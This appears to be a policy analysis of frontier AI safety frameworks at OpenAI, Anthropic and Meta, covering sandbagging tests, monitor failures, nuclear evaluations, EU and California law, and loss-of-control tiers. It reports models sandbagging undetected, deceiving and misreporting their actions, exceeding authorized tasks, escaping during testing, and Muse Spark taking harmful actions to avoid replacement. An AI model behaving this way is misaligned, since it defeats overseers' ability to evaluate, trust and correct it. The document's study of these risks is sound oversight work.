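A result can still count indirectly. Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, so the potential response for Undermining Safeguards applied, and OpenAI's safeguards case had to hold up against the abilities OpenAI had found in Astra. OpenAI relied mainly on evidence that Astra was well aligned, with monitoring as an extra layer. That argument is reasonable for active sabotage, which monitors that saw the full record usually caught. It is weaker for sandbagging, because the evidence of alignment comes largely from tests,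 and OpenAI had just found that it could not reliably tell when Astra was holding back.

The weakness matters most for AI self-improvement, the only Tracked Category in which OpenAI rated Astra below High. The framework suggests assuming a conservative upper bound for a model that sandbags, but OpenAI did not describe adjusting Astra's self-improvement scores in this way. Astra had scored higher than Sol on the debugging test, and OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had sandbagged on the self-improvement tests, but the monitors that could have supplied such evidence had failed.

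On 28 September, three weeks after Astra's release, OpenAI did stop a model over poor alignment results, cancelling the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". Giving up a flagship product just before its annual developer conference is good evidence that OpenAI takes such results seriously.

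OpenAI set that bar itself and could lower it for the next model. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for the decision but argues that a private company should not be the one making it. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership can decide on a release without the Safety Advisory Group, though the board can reverse that decision.

OpenAI has since made its process more formal. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use and from there to the public. OpenAI also says it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. The 2025 framework had no regular point at which a bad sabotage result could stop a model. These reviews create one, but OpenAI has not published what result would stop a model.

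The closest OpenAI has come is a promise in the Astra card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate that good behaviour carries over to unfamiliar situations. It did not specify the limit. The limit could be a minimum share of instructed sandbagging that its everyday monitoring must catch. On the questions about dangerous knowledge, that monitoring caught almost none of the instructed sandbagging by either Sol or Astra, so even a very low minimum would have held back both models until OpenAI improved its monitors.

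## Nuclear and radiological weapons: set aside because the knowledge is classified

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research status in April 2025. One of its main reasons was that it doesn't have the right answers to test questions about nuclear weapons, because governments keep them secret. By contrast, it had the answers and everything else it needed to test Astra for sandbagging. A year before OpenAI's change, Anthropic had partly worked around this secrecy by letting US government specialists test its models, but the results of those tests are also secret.

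### Two effects of secrecy

In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI argues that a nuclear weapon is very hard to build. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the knowledge needed for a working weapon is extensive and classified. OpenAI also lists physical barriers: fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction), specialised equipment and ballistics. It concludes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting because of these demands and the legal controls on information and equipment.

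One nuclear explosion in a city could kill far more people than OpenAI's definition of severe harm requires. Whether to include nuclear weapons in the framework therefore depends on whether the danger can be measured and whether AI would add to it.

Secrecy lowers the risk by keeping weapon designs away from would-be builders, and probably out of a model's training data. But it also keeps the designs away from testers, so OpenAI can't easily check how much protection the secrecy still gives. Virologists outside government can tell whether a model's answer about a failed culture is right, but only someone with access to classified data could reliably tell whether a model's design for a warhead component would work, and that person might not be allowed to tell OpenAI.

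The physical barriers are a good reason to worry less about a small group with a chatbot, but they are less reassuring when a government already has enrichment plants and engineers and is stuck on a technical problem. OpenAI's definition of the category covers this case, since it includes a model that could "significantly accelerate" the development of a nuclear threat while remaining undetected.

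Tracking is also possible despite the secrecy. Under version 2, a danger counts as measurable if OpenAI can "construct or adopt" a suitable test, so it could adopt one that a government runs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 gives the same reasoning almost word for word.

### What a refusal test measures

OpenAI still does some testing of its models for nuclear risks. It builds safeguards to stop them from helping with high-risk questions about building weapons, and tests how well they follow its refusal policies. The tests are useful because a refusal is the first obstacle most people seeking such help would meet.

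But a refusal test measures whether a model will help with a weapon, and a capability test is needed to measure whether it could. A model that refuses all of 1,000 requests gets the same score whether it lacks useful knowledge or has a great deal of it and is well trained in when to refuse.

The difference matters once someone gets past the refusals. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol kept almost all of its hacking ability when jailbroken. If the same were true of nuclear questions, anyone with a working jailbreak could get whatever nuclear information the model contained. OpenAI has committed to testing versions that rarely refuse, but only for its Tracked Categories.

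Without a capability test, OpenAI also can't tell how reliable the refusals have to be. A 95% refusal rate is high enough if the model's other answers contain nothing beyond a university textbook, but far too low if they could solve a real design problem.

### The government's tests of Claude

Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025) describes the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) as a semi-autonomous part of the US Department of Energy that maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile. Anthropic formed a partnership with the agency in early 2024. Over about a year, NNSA staff red-teamed Claude in a secure environment, which means they tried to get it to give dangerous help. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), Wendin Smith, a senior NNSA official, called testing for "nuclear or radiological risks" a national security imperative.

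This arrangement lets people who know the right answers judge the model's output. However, NNSA shares only "high-level metrics and guidance" with Anthropic, according to the Claude Opus 4 system card. Anthropic ran no nuclear or radiological tests of its own and does not publish NNSA's results, so the public doesn't know which tasks the testers set, whether they used a version of Claude without its usual refusals, or how much Claude helped them.

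High-level metrics could still be enough for a capability threshold. To decide on a release, a developer only needs to know whether the model is above or below an agreed level. NNSA could keep the questions and grading secret and share only that result. This option weakens OpenAI's case for leaving the domain without a threshold, although it would make OpenAI dependent on the agency's time and goodwill for every major release.

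Anthropic said in August 2025 that it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that any developer, including OpenAI and Google, could work with NNSA in the same way. In version 2, OpenAI promised to consult US national security officials on how best to assess nuclear risks, and it made a similar promise in May 2026. OpenAI did not name an agency, a test or a date in either promise. It may have arranged classified tests that it can't announce, but its published promises are not evidence that any took place.

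### A filter with 96% accuracy

After the red-teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to use it. The staff used the list to build a classifier, an AI system that labels conversations much as a spam filter labels email. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported the classifier's launch on 21 August 2025.

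Because Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations and NNSA couldn't share classified information, they tested the classifier on invented prompts, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labeled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

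Since every error was a missed threat, these figures imply that almost three-quarters of the prompts were concerning. With 300 prompts, that would be about 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed 11, and only about 80 harmless ones. With no false alarms among 80 prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%.

Even a much lower rate of false alarms would matter, because almost all real conversations are harmless. If 100 conversations in a million were concerning, and the classifier caught 95 of them but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms. When Anthropic tried the classifier on part of Claude's traffic, the false alarms included conversations about events in the Middle East that had put nuclear weapons in the news. Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together.

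The classifier also caught members of Anthropic's red team who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but their prompts were deliberately alarming, unlike those a careful weapons builder would use. Anthropic gave no detection rate for real conversations. That rate would be difficult to measure because nobody knows how many dangerous conversations the classifier missed.

The 96% figure measures how well a filter sorts conversations. Like a refusal rate, it doesn't show what Claude could contribute to a weapon if the filter failed.

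In Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, whose background is in nuclear safety, called Anthropic's promise security theater. She argued that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect.

Khlaaf is probably right that Claude has never seen a complete working design. But a model might work out some of the missing steps from published physics, or speed up the many parts of a weapons programme that aren't secret, such as writing simulation software. Evidence from biology and chemistry suggests this ability is still limited. Experts who tested Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) found that it rarely produced novel ideas and sometimes got quantities wrong by a factor of ten or more. These weaknesses may not carry over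 to nuclear engineering, which relies more on calculation than laboratory biology does. Reasoning from training data alone can't settle the question, but NNSA is in a position to find out.

### Nuclear weapons leave Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's written policy has since moved closer to OpenAI's. In May 2025, Anthropic had a single capability threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, though it relied on outside partners for everything except biology. The weapons thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, name only chemical and biological weapons.

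The change came by February, when Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assessed four categories of catastrophic risk: known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, sabotage by AI models, and automated research. Anthropic's description of automated research mentions weapons development as one of the fields where fast progress could be dangerous, but for now the company evaluates only research on AI itself in this category.

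Anthropic says it wants the policy to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and deals with legal requirements in separate documents. One of these, its Frontier Compliance Framework, does cover radiological and nuclear threats. But the September 2026 system card has a long section on chemical and biological weapons and none on nuclear or radiological ones. The same is true of the summaries of newer Claude models in Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026). NNSA may still be testing each model, but readers can't confirm this from the summaries.

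### Radiological weapons

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The best-known type, the dirty bomb, uses conventional explosives, so its maker would need neither fissile material nor a classified warhead design. Hospitals and industrial companies use radioactive sources, which are much more widespread than weapons-grade uranium, although regulators control the stronger ones.

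OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons to research status together, but the barriers it lists are to obtaining a nuclear weapon. It calls radiological weapons a "related but distinct" risk and says that its nuclear work informs its radiological work. It gives priority to nuclear research because nuclear weapons would probably do much more harm. That is a sensible reason to study them first, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI couldn't measure how much a model helps with a radiological weapon. Much of the relevant knowledge is probably unclassified, in which case experts outside government could grade a model's answers, as they do in biology.

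OpenAI might have other good reasons not to track radiological weapons. A dirty bomb would probably kill far fewer than thousands of people, so it could meet OpenAI's severity threshold only through economic damage, for example by making a business district unusable for years. A model might also add little to the risk if the hardest step is getting the material. OpenAI did not make these arguments about severity and novelty when it explained the move. It could investigate both without access to nuclear secrets, by asking specialists to estimate the cost of contamination and by comparing the plans of novices who have a model with those of novices who have only a search engine.

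Anthropic's published results show little about how well its classifier detects radiological misuse. NNSA's evaluations cover both nuclear and radiological risks, but the 94.8% detection rate is for questions about nuclear weapons. The classifier is also supposed to allow conversations about nuclear medicine. Someone planning to misuse a hospital's radioactive source might ask questions much like a technician's, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for such cases.

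### What the public can learn from secret results

The public can reasonably conclude that people with the right expertise examined some Claude models in 2024 and 2025, and that Anthropic improved its monitoring as a result. NNSA knows far more about nuclear weapons than any AI company, and it doesn't profit from sales of Claude. But it was not entirely detached. Axios reported that the partnership was also looking for ways to use Claude safely in top-secret settings.

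Readers can't tell from Anthropic's announcement how Claude performed in the test, because Anthropic could have made the same announcement whether Claude was useless or moderately useful to a weapons designer. The classifier doesn't show that Claude was useful, since Anthropic might have built it purely as a precaution. The government might not have stepped in even if Claude had proved dangerous, because the cooperation is voluntary and Anthropic's announcement describes no rule that would let NNSA's findings delay a release.

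NNSA and the developers could disclose more without revealing secrets. They could name the models tested, give the test dates, and state whether the testers used a version that does not refuse requests. They could also state whether each model stayed below a preset level of ability, but this would be riskier. Announcing that a model already on sale had failed would show potential weapons builders which one to use. If NNSA published only reassuring verdicts, builders could take a missing verdict as the same hint.

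Testing before release would avoid most of this problem. If a model failed, the public would not yet have access to it, and the developer could hold it back or add safeguards without explaining why. For each model released, NNSA would only have to confirm that it had finished testing and that the model, with its safeguards, met the agreed standard.

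## Harmful manipulation and loss of control in OpenAI's 2026 legal framework

OpenAI's published policies began covering persuasion again on 28 May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation". It is one of four domains in the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to meet legal duties in the European Union and California. The others are cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI describes levels of capability for those three but not for harmful manipulation, and says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess that risk.

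### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most advanced general-purpose models they offer in Europe. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is in this group. Companies can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI and Google agreed to the Code, while Meta refused and cited "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. Meta must still obey the Act but can show its compliance in another way.

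The Code's safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, specifies four systemic risks:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear: enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
- Cyber offence: enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
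- Loss of control: people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Possible causes include self-replication, deception and resistance to having its goals changed.
- Harmful manipulation: enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or high-stakes decision-makers. The means are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect the influence.

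Signatories must look for other systemic risks too, but they must always assess these four, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in its summary. Manipulation could have ended up with a weaker status. Fortune (2025) reported in April that some members of the European Parliament were worried about a draft of the Code that made testing for disinformation and harm to democracy voluntary.

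For each of the four, a signatory must run state-of-the-art evaluations of the model, estimate how probable and severe the harm is, and keep monitoring after release. It must also define risk tiers, the Code's term for levels of danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a level the model has not reached. If the company judges a risk unacceptable, it can't release the model until it has reduced the risk. In most cases independent evaluators must also test the model, and the Code suggests giving evaluation teams at least 20 business days.

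The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand documents and access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

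### California's transparency act

California's governor signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and summarise their risk assessments whenever they release a new frontier model.

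The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk by both the size of the harm and its cause. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by evading the control of its developer or user, or by acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or to a crime such as murder, extortion or theft.

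That definition does not include manipulation. Even if a company sold a model that wins elections for paying customers, California's act would not require the company's framework to mention it. OpenAI's duty to address manipulation therefore comes only from the European rules, whereas both sets of rules cover loss of control.

The act also requires less than the Code. According to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature, it sets no particular standards and "simply requires developers to explain whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Each company decides how much to promise and can be fined for breaking those promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) adds that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

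OpenAI now designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under California law, so breaking a promise that appears only in the older Preparedness Framework may be harder to punish. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a safeguard in the Preparedness Framework. The act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk would still apply to both documents.

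### A lower bar for severe harm

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers risks of severe harm, "including" those in which a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage or losses from a single incident. OpenAI took these figures from California law. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so the new threshold for economic damage is at least 200 times lower. A theft averaging $100,000 from each of ten thousand pension accounts could reach the new threshold if the losses counted as one incident, but it would be far too small for the Preparedness Framework.

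OpenAI's threshold leaves out the serious injuries that California's act counts, so an accident that killed ten people and seriously injured sixty would meet the act's threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI says elsewhere in the document that it intends to cover catastrophic risks as the act defines them.

The single-incident rule fits manipulation poorly, because an influence campaign consists of many conversations over weeks or months and its main damage may be political. The Code avoids this problem because its definition refers to democratic processes and fundamental rights and sets no minimum number of deaths. OpenAI still lists harmful manipulation as a category, but doesn't say how large a campaign would have to be to count as severe harm.

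The lower bar has also barely changed the level of capability that OpenAI treats as dangerous. For cyberattack and biological weapons, the upper two tiers largely repeat the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical thresholds, which OpenAI designed around much larger disasters.

### The four domains side by side

| Domain | Tiers | What a model at the top tier can do | Status in the Preparedness Framework |
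|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or carry out novel attacks from a high-level goal | Tracked |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a biological one with no human intervention | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological in research |
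| Loss of control | Three, exploratory outside self-improvement | Outdo the best experts on most complex projects, work alone for long periods and hide from monitors | Self-improvement tracked; autonomy, replication, sandbagging and undermining safeguards in research |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No description | Outside the framework |

Even the well-developed rows have gaps. The two upper weapons tiers mention biological and chemical threats but not nuclear or radiological ones, although the Code names all four. OpenAI again cites classification as the reason, but the Code's examples of evaluation methods include "proxy evaluations for classified materials".

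OpenAI's cyber tiers were adequate in May but no longer are. The top tier is worded almost identically to the Critical threshold, which GPT-6 Astra met in September. Astra has therefore reached every tier, but the Code requires one it has not reached, so OpenAI would need to add a fourth.

The new framework improves most on the old one in its coverage of loss of control. OpenAI previously had no thresholds for long-range autonomy, replication or sandbagging, and now it has a draft. At Tier 1, a model reliably finishes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow tests that prompt it to. At Tier 2, it matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it can acquire resources while people actively try to stop it.

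These descriptions would be hard to apply. Each tier combines general competence with stealth, and a model may have much more of one than the other. Astra, for example, fits Tier 2 in hiding deliberate failures on tests, but not in active sabotage, which monitors with a full record usually caught. OpenAI gives no figure for how often a model must escape detection to do so "reliably", so two testers could reasonably put Astra in different tiers. The Code calls for measurable tiers and makes no exception for exploratory ones.

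The framework is also limited in scope. It applies to models that OpenAI has released and, "in some cases", to those it uses internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. Whether it would have covered the unreleased prototype behind the Hugging Face break-in depends on how OpenAI interprets "in some cases".

### Whether the manipulation entry satisfies the Code

The section on harmful manipulation is one short paragraph. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" because the field is new, and writes that "this risk tier" may change substantially, although no tier appears on the page. It argues that many of the risks, especially influence operations, are best handled by measures such as monitoring after release, "rather than model evaluations before deployment".

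There is a reasonable case for this, since monitoring has exposed influence campaigns that no test before release could have found. The Code also leaves room for new methods, as one of its recitals encourages recognizing companies that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The Code is voluntary, so the Commission could fine OpenAI only for breaching the AI Act itself, and a missing tier would not by itself prove a breach.

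But the Code calls for monitoring in addition to evaluations. A company may replace measurable tiers with other criteria only if tiers don't suit the risk and the risk is not one of the specified four. Harmful manipulation is one of the four, so it is excluded from the exception that OpenAI's argument depends on. To rely on the recital, OpenAI would also have to show that monitoring works at least as well as testing, and the framework contains no evidence that it does.

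OpenAI's definition of harmful manipulation makes monitoring look more sufficient than it is. The Code covers distortion of "behaviour or beliefs" and mentions high-stakes decision-makers as targets. OpenAI refers only to behaviour, and its examples are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns. Investigators can detect such campaigns from patterns across many accounts, but they might miss a chatbot that gradually talked one finance minister into a disastrous policy, because the only evidence would be a single, ordinary-looking conversation.

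On the published text, OpenAI's treatment of manipulation falls short of the Code, which requires companies to estimate the severity and probability of harm for every specified risk. OpenAI writes that it "currently" makes these estimates for the other three domains, and that its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. OpenAI's best defence is that the document is a summary of a fuller framework, and the Code lets companies remove sensitive material from summaries while giving the AI Office the unredacted text. That could explain other omissions, such as the safeguards that each tier requires and OpenAI's forecasts of when its models will reach the next one. It is a less convincing explanation for manipulation, because there OpenAI is describing the state of its work.

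OpenAI could build on its own 2023 persuasion scale, Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation and the published experiments. A tier could specify an effect larger than elite debaters achieve, with a higher tier for effects that last. Those numbers would be somewhat arbitrary, as OpenAI's warning lines in biology already are.

### METR's example of a framework for the same Code

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a useful comparison. It is a template that binds no company, and METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer. The August draft draws mainly on the Code, and the November 2025 update also draws on California's act.

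METR's hypothetical developer always assesses the four specified risks and keeps the Code's wording on beliefs and high-stakes decision-makers. It defines tiers for every risk it selects, including at least one beyond its models' current abilities. For example, a model reaches one cyber tier if it solves half of the hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. This is concrete enough that testers would know what to count, even if they disagreed about which challenges to use.

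The example supports the reading that manipulation needs a tier. It is weaker evidence that a good tier is easy to write, because METR has no product to release and admits that its descriptions don't always explain how to measure a tier. METR also warns that the November draft may not fully comply with either set of rules, and says it doesn't consider the draft state-of-the-art.

### Enforcement by December 2026

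The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026), dates them to 24 August and writes that companies with systemic-risk models received additional questions. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and reports that one set covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The last topic matters here because OpenAI relies on monitoring to address manipulation, but the Commission has not named the companies it contacted.

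Its most visible case concerns hacking. Foo reported for Reuters, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, that by 31 July the Commission was in talks with both companies about break-ins by their models. By October it was investigating them, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which noted doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Code asks for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. California's definition of a critical incident is narrower. It includes a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, although a separate clause covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer.

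Laura Lazaro Cabrera, a director at the Center for Democracy & Technology, had warned against this concentration in August. In Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026), she urged the Commission not to spend its enforcement resources "solely" on cyber offence and loss of control, and to ask whether companies had adequately considered risks to society and fundamental rights. A missing test for manipulation gives a regulator a less obvious place to start than a hacking incident, which produces victims and logs.

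The law has so far required OpenAI to name manipulation as a risk, but not to publish a test for it. The AI Office could change that, since it can demand OpenAI's evaluation records and, if they are inadequate, evaluate the models itself. California's first annual reports, due from January 2027, will add little because they will cover safety incidents and whistleblower complaints in anonymised form, and the act does not require them to list the domains each company tested.

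## Meta's first framework: domains never listed

Meta's first framework, dated February 2025, listed only two risk domains: cybersecurity, and chemical and biological risks. It left out nuclear and radiological weapons, political persuasion, loss of control and AI research. Meta added loss of control, including AI research, in April 2026 and has since tested its Muse models for both. Meta now names nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for research but still leaves out political persuasion.

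### Working back from catastrophes

In its Frontier AI Framework, Meta (2025) began with the disasters it wanted to prevent and worked back to the abilities a model would need to cause them. One was a fully automated break-in at a company with up-to-date software and good security. Meta wrote a scenario in which an attacker uses a model to hold the company to ransom, which costs the attacker much less than buying the same service on the black market. The model would have to solve complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional, so Meta would test for that ability.

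Each scenario describes only an essential part of the route to a disaster. Meta reasoned that if a model could not "uniquely enable" that part, nobody could use the model to cause the disaster. This approach saves a lot of testing, but it works only if every route to the disaster includes the part Meta chose.

Meta included an outcome only if it was plausible, catastrophic, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Meta's framework partly informed OpenAI's five criteria, four of which closely match Meta's. The fifth is measurability, which Meta also partly requires, because it counts a risk as plausible only if it can simulate a scenario that leads to that risk.

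Meta gave two reasons for keeping the list short. It wanted to focus on the most urgent outcomes instead of "theoretical risks" that its technology might never present. It also wanted to avoid calling a model dangerous just because it had an ability with some harmful uses, since that could hold back useful models. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) similarly argues that, across the industry, a few risks deserve the special rules in these frameworks because they have a credible path to extreme harm and their effects could be immediate or irreversible.

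These are reasonable arguments for a short list, but they don't explain why Meta chose these domains. Meta did not say which criterion each missing domain failed, so readers can't tell whether Meta had judged loss of control implausible or had not studied it enough to decide. The "net new" criterion was also looser than OpenAI's, because it compared a risk with what people could do using "existing tools and resources", which could include other companies' AI models. The 2026 version fixes this by excluding general-purpose AI from the comparison.

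Meta's framework covered one form of persuasion from the start. Its cybersecurity outcomes included widespread economic damage from long-running scams, which depend on winning a victim's trust. The framework did not cover models that could change how people voted.

An omission was also riskier for Meta than for OpenAI, because Meta intended to keep publishing its models' weights. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or see how they use it, so testing before release is the last good chance to find a danger.

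### How a scoring study treated coverage

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta came fourth with 21%, despite its short list of risk domains. It scored highest for risk modelling, at 41%, largely because it published a threat scenario for each outcome.

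The researchers looked for four domains: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and automated AI research, which they group with loss of control. Meta's first framework covered cyberattack and chemical and biological weapons, but not radiological or nuclear weapons. Most of the companies covered two to four domains. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also concluded that developers' frameworks focus on a subset of risk domains.

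In this study, a company can score higher by listing more risks, even without testing for them. Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four domains, after adding a threshold for manipulation, yet it scored 43% for covering known risks while OpenAI scored 63%. Stelling and colleagues wrote that OpenAI stood out for dividing autonomy into "tracked subcategories": long-range autonomy, sandbagging, autonomous replication and undermining safeguards. But all four are Research Categories, which require no tests.

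The researchers acknowledge that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. That is a fair way to compare documents, and naming a domain has some value because outsiders can then ask what the company has done about it. But readers can learn little from the coverage score about which dangers a company would detect. The study also covers only the frameworks. It notes that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although xAI had promised in its framework to share test results. AI Lab Watch, which also considers what companies do outside their frameworks, gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas the two were almost level in this study.

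On a separate criterion, whether companies justify leaving a domain out, only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10%. This seems harsh on Cohere, which openly rejected nuclear, radiological and self-replication risks because it considered the research on them immature. Its reason may be poor, but readers can at least dispute it. Meta and OpenAI published criteria for including domains but did not apply them to the ones they had excluded.

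The study was also strict about the search for unknown risks, finding that no company had committed to a process for identifying new domains. Yet Meta's framework promised periodic workshops in which experts would look for new catastrophic outcomes. The study was mainly looking for open-ended red-teaming, where testers probe a model without deciding in advance what they expect to find. That can reveal dangers nobody in a workshop would have suggested, but the workshops were still a process, and a year later Meta's list of domains had grown.

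### What Meta added in 2026

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, replaced the first version. The table compares the two and shows what Meta reported testing in its first Muse model, Muse Spark, later that month.

| Domain | February 2025 | April 2026 | Muse Spark report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Listed | Listed | Tested and rated |
| Chemical and biological | Listed | Listed | Tested and rated |
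| Automated AI research | Not listed | Part of loss of control | Tested and rated |
| Sandbagging and evading monitors | Not listed | Part of loss of control | Tested and rated |
| Self-copying and escape from containment | Not listed | Named for research | Tested, but not used in the rating |
| Nuclear and radiological | Not listed | Named for research | No section |
| Physical autonomy, such as control of drone swarms | Not listed | Named for research | No section |
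| Persuasion | Scams only | Scams only | Social engineering, under cybersecurity |

Meta had to adapt its method to cover loss of control. The method works back from a disaster that has already been described, but Meta concluded that many of the harms from an uncontrolled model can't be foreseen. It therefore defined the outcomes as two failures of its own controls: losing the ability to judge a model's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in use. Meta assumes that such failures would eventually lead to catastrophic harm.

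Meta could add persuasion in a similar way. It could define the outcome as a model's ability to shift many people's beliefs by a set amount, without predicting which election or epidemic would be affected. The requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable would still be an obstacle, as it is at OpenAI, but Meta did not apply it strictly to loss of control. Its research list includes people gradually losing the skill to supervise AI as they come to depend on it.

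OpenAI cites secrecy for leaving nuclear weapons unrated, while Meta argues that the main barrier is getting the material, which expert information from a model would not remove. Meta's argument is decent for a small group trying to build a nuclear bomb, but less convincing for radiological weapons, whose materials are far more widespread. Meta gives no separate reason for omitting radiological weapons.

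The new version covers more but requires less when a model proves dangerous. Under the first framework, Meta would pause development of a model that reached the critical threshold while it investigated, and would stop if it could not reduce the risk. The change log records that "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The first change removed an explicit pause, but the second is mostly one of wording, since the old version also aimed to reduce the risk of such models to a moderate level. But Meta also made it easier for a model to count as dangerous. For most purposes, a model now only has to "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, whereas before it had to enable one that would otherwise have been impossible.

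### Results for the Muse models

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, rates the model's loss-of-control risk "moderate or lower", the lowest level. Meta set warning thresholds for AI research in advance. Muse Spark solved 42.9% of software problems that take a professional more than an hour, below the threshold of about 50%. It earned a medal in machine-learning competitions 15.8% of the time, below the threshold of 60%. It used an average of about four of the 24 hours allowed for each competition, so a set-up that made it keep working might have raised its score.

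Meta also told the model to do badly on questions about dangerous biology and chemistry while keeping up its performance elsewhere. The model could do this, but when it knew it was being monitored, a simple monitor caught it more than 90% of the time. OpenAI's monitors did far worse with GPT-6 Astra, a later model, although the tests were different. Meta found little sign that Muse Spark would underperform without being told to, but acknowledged that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make its results look credible.

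The results on the model's own inclinations were worse. In Agentic Misalignment, a test of whether an AI agent will do harm to reach its goal or avoid replacement, Muse Spark took harmful actions 47.7% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did. The framework gives 50% as an example of an acceptable maximum, so Muse Spark passed, but a limit that allows harmful actions in almost half of cases is very lenient. Meta noted that it was not yet offering the model as an agent.

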